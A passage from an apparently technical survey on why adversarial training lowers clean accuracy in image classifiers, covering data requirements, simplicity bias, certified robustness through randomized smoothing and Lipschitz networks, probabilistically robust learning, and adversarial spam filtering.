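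One example is enough for clean accuracy in this problem at any *d*, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With too few examples, the best possible estimate of every feature's centre is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract the whole estimate from each input, which removes every difference between the classes that the learner has learned.

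The extra examples don't always need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error much as TRADES does. One part comes from the model's answers changing under attack, and a trainer can reduce that part without knowing the right answers.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any alteration smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough. MNIST pictures are almost pure black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data that a network needed on them, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

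Networks trained on photographs show the same shortage of data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Under attack, a hardened CIFAR-10 network classified all its training images correctly but only 47% of its test images.

These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. In the Gaussian problem, the averaging classifier becomes both accurate and robust as examples accumulate, with no trade-off between the two.

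### Correct extra data that raises clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* explains the fall in accuracy with a regression problem. The target is an exact weighted sum of the features, so the true weights predict it perfectly. There are too few examples to determine those weights, and the learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data.

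Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 10), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 10. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 10). Hardening adds an altered copy, (0.1, 0.1, 0.99), whose correct target is still 10. To fit both inputs, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The model now predicts the correct target for both inputs, but it gives weight to the second feature, which has no effect on the target.

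The harm depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and the average square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The original model's average squared error is 1² × 1 = 1, and the hardened model's is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75. Hardening nearly triples the clean error, even though every training target was correct and a perfect rule was available. If both features had an average square of 1, hardening would instead halve the error to 0.5.

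So accuracy falls because the learner counts all weights equally when it minimizes their size, while errors in some weights reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs much more than errors in others. The loss disappears when the examples vary in enough directions to determine every weight.

Robust self-training removes the mismatch without more labels. A standard model first predicts targets for a large number of unlabelled inputs. The hardened model must then ignore the alterations and otherwise stay as close as possible to those predictions. Because it now has many ordinary inputs to match, it avoids putting weight on the second feature:

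| Training | First two weights | Average squared error on ordinary inputs | Change in prediction under the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| With the altered copy | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training provably never has a higher clean error than the standard model it starts from. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

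More data does not always shrink the accuracy gap, though. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that extra examples can widen the gap between hardened and standard models in Gaussian and binary-feature problems, and worked out whether and when it starts to narrow. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that as data accumulates, the gap grows and then shrinks to nothing if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. Limited data can therefore explain the whole loss only when the attacker's budget is small for the task.

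### Rules too simple to be robust

A model may also be too simple to represent the robust rule, however much data it is trained on. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) takes human vision as proof that robust classifiers exist, and constructs tasks where every simple classifier must trade accuracy for robustness but a more complex one need not.

In the easier construction, each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5. With 40,000 features, the average of all features, multiplied by the label, is about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so a classifier that takes the sign of the average is almost always right. An attacker can move the average to −0.48, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A linear classifier that uses a single feature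 is safe from the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Adding features raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier has high robust accuracy here.

Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before averaging completely undoes the attack, and the resulting classifier has almost perfect standard and robust accuracy. The trade-off seen with linear classifiers is therefore not built into this task.

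The other construction has no easy fix like rounding. The input contains a string of random bits, and the label is a function of those bits that is extremely hard to compute. The input also has an extra feature that reveals the label, but only by a difference of ε. A standard classifier reads that feature and is always right. A perfect robust classifier exists in principle, but it has to compute the hard function because an attacker can erase the extra feature. This can take time exponential in the number of bits, which makes the classifier impractical to run.

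This weakens the optimistic reading of the simplicity argument. If real pictures contain such shortcuts, the loss of accuracy would persist for every model that can feasibly be trained, even though the task doesn't require it. Nakkiran considers functions that hard unlikely to occur in nature, but points out that a function only needs to be too hard for the networks currently in use to cause the loss.

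Recent evidence on model complexity is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that adjusting image models to represent more complex functions usually made them more robust to gradient-based attacks such as PGD. Less complexity could still help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. Misleading gradients can make a model look robust to gradient-based attacks when it isn't, so the gains against them may partly reflect weak attacks.

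### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues, by contrast, allow classifiers of any shape. A simplified calculation shows why the most robust boundary stays within order ε of the Bayes boundary when that boundary is smooth, and within order √ε when it has corners. When ε is small, robust error is roughly the natural error plus ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by how densely inputs lie along it. The most robust classifier therefore shortens the boundary where doing so adds little natural error.

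- **Smooth boundary:** If the Bayes region is a disc, shrinking its radius by *t* shortens the boundary in proportion to *t* and saves about ε*t*. It misclassifies a strip of width *t*, but the two classes are almost equally common there, so the cost grows only as *t*². The two balance when *t* is proportional to ε.
- **Corner:** Rounding off a corner at scale *s* also saves about ε*s*. The misclassified area is tiny, about *s*², and the classes are almost equally common in it, so the cost is about *s*³. The two balance when *s* is proportional to √ε.

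The loss in clean accuracy is smaller than the shift in the boundary. In the smooth case, the loss is of order ε², the rate Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found for Gaussian classes.

The theorem assumes that the two classes have continuous densities and that inputs can occur everywhere, including along the boundary. The difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so that the Bayes classifier is unique and stable. The bounds hold inside any fixed bounded region. Yang and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the classes are separated, which leaves a gap with no inputs where the boundary would go. Both arguments point to a small loss of accuracy, but their assumptions can't both hold for the same images.

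The Tsipras theorem doesn't conflict with this, since its budget is twice the weak features' mean, while Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the budget shrinks. For a classifier that averages the same 10,000 weak features, robust accuracy depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Share of the weak features' mean (0.03) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | one tenth | 99.7% |
| 0.015 | half | 93% |
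| 0.03 | equal | 50% |
| 0.06 | double | 0.1% |

When the perturbation budget is a tenth of the mean, the most accurate rule is almost perfectly robust, and hardening loses a negligible amount of accuracy. The geometric theorem guarantees this kind of behaviour once the budget is small enough, but its constant depends on the data, so a defender can't tell from the theorem alone whether 8/255 is small enough for photographs.

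The constant is a serious limitation in high dimensions because, in the smooth case, it grows in proportion to the number of features, *d*. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, ε times *d* is about 95, while each value ranges only from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound doesn't restrict where the boundary can move.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training data, in which the number of examples must grow roughly as ε^(−2*d*) in the smooth case. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ examples. The theorem shows that an unrestricted classifier need not lose much accuracy if the budget is small enough, but it gives no reason to think anyone could learn such a classifier for photographs from examples alone.

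### An objective that demands constant probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the drop in accuracy to the training objective. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the true probabilities can change gradually between inputs. Suppose people would label a blurry picture "cat" 90% of the time, and a slightly altered version only 70% of the time. Adversarial training compares the model's output on the altered picture with the label of the original, so it pushes the model toward 90% on both, although 70% is correct for the altered one.

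Write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. The usual objective and the replacement that Pang and colleagues propose, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), differ in one place:

$$\text{usual}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]\qquad \text{SCORE}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here KL is the same divergence that TRADES uses, and *x*′ ranges over the altered versions of *x* within the budget. A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Under the usual objective, its loss is above zero wherever the true probabilities vary within the budget, so a flatter, less accurate model can have a lower loss.

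Nobody knows the true probabilities on altered pictures, so trainers can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues therefore replace KL with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual loss and SCORE then differ by at most a constant *C*, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual loss lowers SCORE at first. Once the usual loss falls below *C*, the model's predictions vary less within the budget than the true probabilities do, and lowering the loss further raises SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with *C* of about 0.12, SCORE started rising at that point while the usual loss kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest this is why long adversarial training often makes models worse on new data.

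Training with plain distances worked poorly, so the method uses squared error. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. Clean accuracy is still about ten points below that of standard networks. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice, and attribute it to limited training data.

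The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. When Pang and colleagues analyze accuracy, they assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the most probable label. Under that assumption, SCORE and the usual robust accuracy agree, and the Bayes classifier is already the most robust one. The assumption fails in the Tsipras problem, where the attack changes the most probable label. Redefining the loss can fix a flaw in training, but the claim that robustness and accuracy are compatible still depends on something like separation between the classes.

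The definition of robustness matters more when labels are uncertain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes a model that is correct on every nearby input from one that is correct on the original input and gives the same answer nearby. The first is harder to achieve where classes overlap. Requiring only the same answer nearby is too weak, because a useless classifier that always gives the same label would qualify.

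One experiment supports the idea that adversarial training perturbs some pictures too strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the pictures that the model classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the perturbations on these pictures during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other pictures severely reduced robust accuracy. At least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from perturbations that add almost no robustness.

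### From a rule that exists to a rule that training finds

Yang and colleagues' own networks fall well short of the classification rule they proved possible. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of test pictures. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training pictures and 83.5% on test pictures, while a standard network reached 93.8% on test pictures. The hardened network was much smoother near the data than the standard one, in line with the proof, but it still made far more mistakes on new pictures than on its training pictures.

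Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising examples. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy barely changed. So some of the cost came from poor training methods, but most of the CIFAR-10 gap remained. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

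Better training methods may not always be enough, since finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard. Nakkiran cites a learning task, constructed by Bubeck and colleagues, in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find it.

Training can also fail on tasks with no such obstacle. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) uses artificial data whose features separate two classes into alternating bands, five in the simple features and seven in the complex ones. At small budgets, adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple features. At larger budgets, a classifier had to combine both kinds to be fully robust, but adversarially trained networks did no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

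## The case for training against the worst input

The main argument for accepting a loss of clean accuracy, whatever its cause, comes from computer security. Researchers measure clean accuracy on randomly drawn pictures, but attackers search for a picture the model gets wrong and can reuse it once they find one.

### Errors that are rare but easy to find

Goodfellow argues in a signed passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) that a model's error rate is what matters when nobody is attacking. Against an attacker, he says, it also matters whether the mistakes are easy to find, whether they recur every time, and whether other models share them.

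Goodfellow's example is the one-step attack, which produces one altered picture for a given picture and budget. Random noise would almost never produce that picture, because a single point has no volume in the set of alterations the budget allows. But most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and an attacker can find it with a single gradient computation.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 94.38% clean accuracy. When each test picture was altered at random 100 times, by up to 8/255 per value, the network classified 91.31% of the altered pictures correctly. For 79% of the test pictures, it was right on at least 99% of the random alterations. Under a PGD attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 1.25%. So for more than three quarters of the pictures, almost every allowed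 alteration is harmless, but the attack finds a harmful one.

A mistake is more valuable to an attacker who can repeat it. A spammer who finds one altered picture that gets past a filter can send it a million times, though it would count as only one mistake on a test set. If models share their mistakes, attackers don't need access to the defender's model to compute alterations. They can compute them on their own network and then try them on the defender's.

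The defender also has to choose a model before the attacker chooses an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of altered inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. An attacker who computes alterations from the model's own parameters will compute different ones after the defender retrains. There is then no fixed distribution to sample from, and good results on past attacks mean little for future ones. Worst-case loss avoids this problem because it is calculated for an attacker who responds to the model as well as the budget allows.

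Most of Goodfellow's co-authors are unconvinced. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Hardening makes this attack easier. The ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues gets about one clean picture in 21 wrong, and their hardened network about one in 8. Altering the pictures takes even fewer tries, about two on average if the attacker can start from any picture, because the hardened network gets just over half of all pictures wrong under a twenty-step attack.

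How much hardening helps therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose the picture. Someone who wants to get any advertisement past a filter can discard pictures that resist alteration and use another. Someone who needs one particular picture to get through, such as an image of a specific person, will fail in nearly half of cases unless they exceed the budget. Hardening also helps more when failed attempts are heavily penalized, such as when a website bans people after the first one. Goodfellow doesn't recommend always planning for the worst input. In most cases, he considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

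### A bound that holds for every small shift

Worst-case loss is also useful when there is no attacker. It limits the loss under any change in the data that moves each input by at most ε and leaves the right label the same. Suppose that a new lens, a compression program or a person moves input *x* by an amount *s*, with ‖*s*‖ ≤ ε. Then, for every input,

$$L(\theta,x+s,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

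because *s* is one of the alterations that the maximum ranges over. Averaging both sides over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+s,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]=\text{worst-case loss}.$$

The proof depends only on the size of *s*, so *s* can be random, differ from picture to picture or depend on the model. No smaller limit would hold for every shift within the budget, because one such shift moves each input to its worst point. A defender with a low worst-case loss doesn't have to predict how the data will change, as long as the changes stay within the budget.

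Many ordinary changes fall outside the bound. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual distance measures. The bound also doesn't cover changes in the mix of pictures the model receives, such as more night scenes. Tests on real data are needed to show whether hardening helps with these changes.

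Even for shifts within the budget, a model with a better worst-case bound can make more errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count has a clean error of 6.4% and a worst-case error of 24.7%. Under any shift within the budget, its error is at most 24.7%, while a standard model that gets 0.5% of clean pictures and every attacked picture wrong could reach 100%. But if nothing shifts, the hardened model makes 640 errors on 10,000 pictures and the standard model makes 50. Between these extremes, the two could make the same number of errors, depending on the break-even attack share.

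The bound covers the random alterations that Robey and colleagues tested. Measured with PGD, their standard network had a worst-case error of about 99% and their adversarially trained one about 53%. Under the random alterations, the standard network got 8.7% of pictures wrong and the adversarially trained one 15.9%. The bound ranks the two networks in the wrong order for this shift because it also allows for a far more damaging shift that didn't happen.

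The bound also requires the true worst-case error, which may be higher than the 24.7% measured with AutoAttack. A defender who wants a reliable limit needs certificates.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier. To classify a picture, the defender makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

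Suppose the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B. Then the smoothed answer stays the same under every alteration with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. If σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog", the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The radius rises to 1.16 with a 99% to 1% split and falls to 0.13 with a 60% to 40% split.

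The formula comes from the worst case consistent with what the defender knows, which is only that the network answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies. These copies form a round cloud centred on the picture, and altering the picture moves the whole cloud by the same amount. The attack does most damage if the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight toward it. For the region to contain 90% of the cloud, the boundary must lie 1.28σ from the centre, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. "Cat" keeps its majority until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary. Beyond that point this network's majority answer changes, so no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone. Because the argument assumes nothing else about the network, the method works on networks of any size.

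Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for *p*_A, then set *p*_B to 1 minus that limit. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. With 100,000 copies, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the lower limit for *p*_A is 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same answer.

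Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. With so few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to decide and the method abstains, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures when σ was 0.25. An attacker could alter pictures, even within the certified radius, to make it abstain far more often, which would also be a successful attack on a defender who has to handle abstentions by hand.

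Noise also lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures, since a network that has seen only clean ones may not recognise them, but heavy noise still hides detail. These are their best ImageNet results for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
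| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying 12% of pictures at a radius of 3 costs 23 points of clean accuracy compared with the network for a radius of 0.5.

These radii are small next to the budgets used to test hardened models. An alteration of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value, which on a 224 by 224 picture adds up to a length of about 6.1. A certificate for a radius of 3 doesn't rule out such an attack, so certified accuracy under ℓ2 can't be compared directly with robust accuracy under ℓ∞.

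### Certificates from limited sensitivity

The other method builds a network whose scores can't change quickly. A network's Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the defender knows a limit on *L*, one run of the network is enough for a certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the ℓ2 radius as

$$R=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

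The numerator is the margin. Moving the input by a distance *d* moves the list of scores by at most *Ld*. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, so it shrinks by at most √2*Ld*. The answer can't change until the margin reaches zero. With *L* = 1 and top scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.35, or about 90/255.

A large margin guarantees little without a limit on *L*. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the picture reduced it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the margin and *L* alike, so the radius stays the same.

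Finding *L* exactly is intractable for large networks, but an upper limit is easy to compute. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that if one layer stretches distances by at most *L*₁ and the next by at most *L*₂, both together stretch them by at most *L*₁*L*₂. This product is usually far too high. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much by every layer, and the certified radius becomes tiny. Designers therefore use layers that never stretch distances. Many of these rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product stays at 1.

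Low sensitivity alone doesn't give large margins, so training has to reward them. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the right class's score before computing the loss. If that amount is √2·*L*·ε, training counts an image as correctly classified only if the right class's original score exceeds every other score by enough to certify a radius of ε.

Randomised smoothing follows the same rule. If each class's score is Φ⁻¹ of its share of the votes, each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input, whatever the network, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2/σ. With σ = 0.5 and a 90% to 10% vote, the margin is 2.56 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit, so the certified radius is again 0.64. Smoothing gets this low sensitivity by averaging over thousands of noisy copies of the input, while a Lipschitz network has it built in and needs only one run.

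### The accuracy cost of a certificate

Limiting a network's sensitivity lowers its clean accuracy because the network can't change its answer sharply between similar pictures of different classes. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks under different limits on *L* and found that a network limited to 1 was much less accurate than one limited to 32. But a higher limit shrinks the certified radius for the same margin, so whoever sets the limit has to trade some accuracy for robustness.

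Until recently these networks were also small, mostly under 32 million parameters, and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to between one and two billion parameters. Their network mixes features with orthogonal matrices. It passes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position, which leaves the features' total length unchanged. Training keeps the matrices orthogonal apart from small errors, which are corrected after each pass through the data.

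On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, with and without extra pictures from an image generator. The radii are ℓ2 distances, and all accuracies are percentages:

| Training pictures | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 only | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
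| With generated pictures | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| With generated pictures | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra training images, the larger network gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy but lost 2.6 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. Hu and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images fixed it. With them, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but certified accuracy at the two larger radii rose by less than a point.

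Results on ImageNet were similar. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width at a fixed depth raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Using sixteen times as many layers raised clean accuracy from 30.7% to 47.5% but certified accuracy only from 22.4% to 26.8%. In these experiments, scaling improved both measures but mostly helped clean accuracy more. One exception was on the full ImageNet, where going from one to two billion parameters added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

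The price of a larger radius is easiest to see in the two-billion-parameter networks. Hu and colleagues trained one for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1:

| Training target | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothed network did better on both measures, with 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy, though they tested it on only 500 pictures. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can produce a false certificate and needs thousands of runs per picture. The risk of a false certificate seems minor for a network that already gets 43% of clean pictures wrong. The computing time is a more serious problem, because a system that classifies pictures as they arrive can't spend 110 seconds on each.

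A certified answer is stable but may still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only right answers, but a defender can compute it only on labeled test data. Certificates are still useful in deployment. If a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.35 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the attack did not change the model's answer.

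Certificates can also be wrong because of flaws in the software that issues them. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers formally checked a published certifying program and found exploitable flaws. The program had certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58 for a model that attacks could fool within that radius. The usual way to estimate a layer's constant starts too low and climbs toward the true value, so stopping early makes *L* too small and the radius too large. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to speed up training, could also cause errors.

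This method is harder to apply to language models because attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Critics of worst-case training say it is too pessimistic, because a picture counts as a failure if any alteration, however rare, fools the model. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) calls the worst-case attacker "too strong and unnatural", especially for inputs with many dimensions. It instead considers a "lazy" attacker who chooses a probability distribution over alterations, from which one is drawn at random.

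Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, proposed an objective with an adjustable setting *q*. Robey and colleagues write it as an average over random alterations δ within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

With *q* = 1, this is the average loss over random alterations. As *q* grows, the largest losses count for more, and the value approaches the worst case. Suppose that a picture has a loss of 0.1 under 99% of alterations and a loss of 5 under the remaining 1%:

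| Objective | Loss for this picture |
|---|---|
| *q* = 1 (average) | 0.15 |
| *q* = 2 | 0.51 |
| *q* = 10 | 3.15 |
| *q* = 100 | 4.77 |
| Worst case | 5 |

For large *q*, the result depends almost entirely on the bad 1%. Random sampling often misses that 1%, so the objective is hard to estimate during training. The value of *q* is also hard for a defender to interpret. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it has no clear relationship to the resulting robustness.

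Robey and colleagues replaced *q* with a tolerance that is easier to interpret. Their method, probabilistically robust learning, counts a picture as a failure only if more than a share β of random alterations fool the model:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(\text{wrong answer on }x+\delta\big)>\beta\,\big\}\Big].$$

The symbol **1** is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, the picture's loss is the smallest value that at most a share β of alterations exceed. In the example, that is 0.1 when β is 2% and 5 when β is 0.5%.

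Such a cut-off is hard to train on, so the trainer uses an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst β of alterations, known in finance as conditional value at risk. At a tolerance of 2%, half of the worst alterations in the example have a loss of 5 and half have a loss of 0.1, so the average is 2.55. In each training step, the trainer draws random alterations of each picture, finds the cut-off that separates the worst share from the rest, and adjusts the network to lower the losses above it. This takes much less computation than adversarial training.

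In theory, the tolerance removes almost all of the loss of accuracy. Robey and colleagues analysed the two Gaussian classes that Dobriban and colleagues had studied, with alterations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The best linear rule has the same form as the fully robust one, but with a smaller radius in place of ε. For inputs with 3,072 values and a tolerance of 1%, that radius is about 4% of ε. In the example where the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the 1% tolerance puts the threshold at 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the most accurate rule and 1.39 for the most robust.

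This is because random alterations in many dimensions rarely point in any particular direction. Most of their length goes into directions that don't affect the answer, so a model allowed to fail on the worst 1% has to resist just the alterations that were already almost harmless. Only a tolerance of exactly zero includes the one direction an attacker would choose. The amount of data needed follows the same pattern. For any tolerance β, Robey and colleagues constructed a learning problem where resisting every alteration takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/β), while resisting all but a share β takes a small fixed number.

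They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages:

| Training method | Clean | Random alterations, average | Pictures right under at least 99% of random alterations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Rice and colleagues' objective | 85.07 | 84.41 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial training | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
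| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Probabilistically robust learning lost about half a point of clean accuracy and performed best of the four methods on random alterations, but it did no better than ordinary training under the PGD attack. The objective of Rice and colleagues lost about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training and gained almost no resistance to the attack, though the developers of a competing method ran that comparison. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, probabilistically robust learning reached 26.03% accuracy under attack, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

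A defender who expects only random noise has good reason to prefer probabilistically robust learning to adversarial training, since it handles noise better and loses much less clean accuracy. The method offers little protection against a capable attacker, who will look for the rare alterations that its tolerance leaves out. When Robey and colleagues lowered the tolerance, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, which is the trade-off the method was meant to avoid.

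## The case for minimising expected loss over the inputs a model will receive

To minimise expected loss, a defender needs to estimate how often attacks will come and how much loss each mistake causes, neither of which is needed when planning for the worst input. With those estimates, the defender can work out whether the added robustness justifies the drop in clean accuracy. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied this approach to spam filters before the adversarial panda picture appeared.

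### Spam filtering with costs on both sides

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter scores 1 for each message it sorts correctly and −1 for each spam message it lets through. It scores −10, −100 or −1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, because losing a real email is much worse than seeing a spam message. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words and loses 1 for each, so disguising a message is worthwhile if it takes no more than about 20 words.

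The ordinary filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a weight that depends on how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer's best move is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues also built an adversary-aware filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it finds the spam messages that the spammer could have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities.

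They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The average scores below are calculated from the filters' error counts, and the maximum score is 1.

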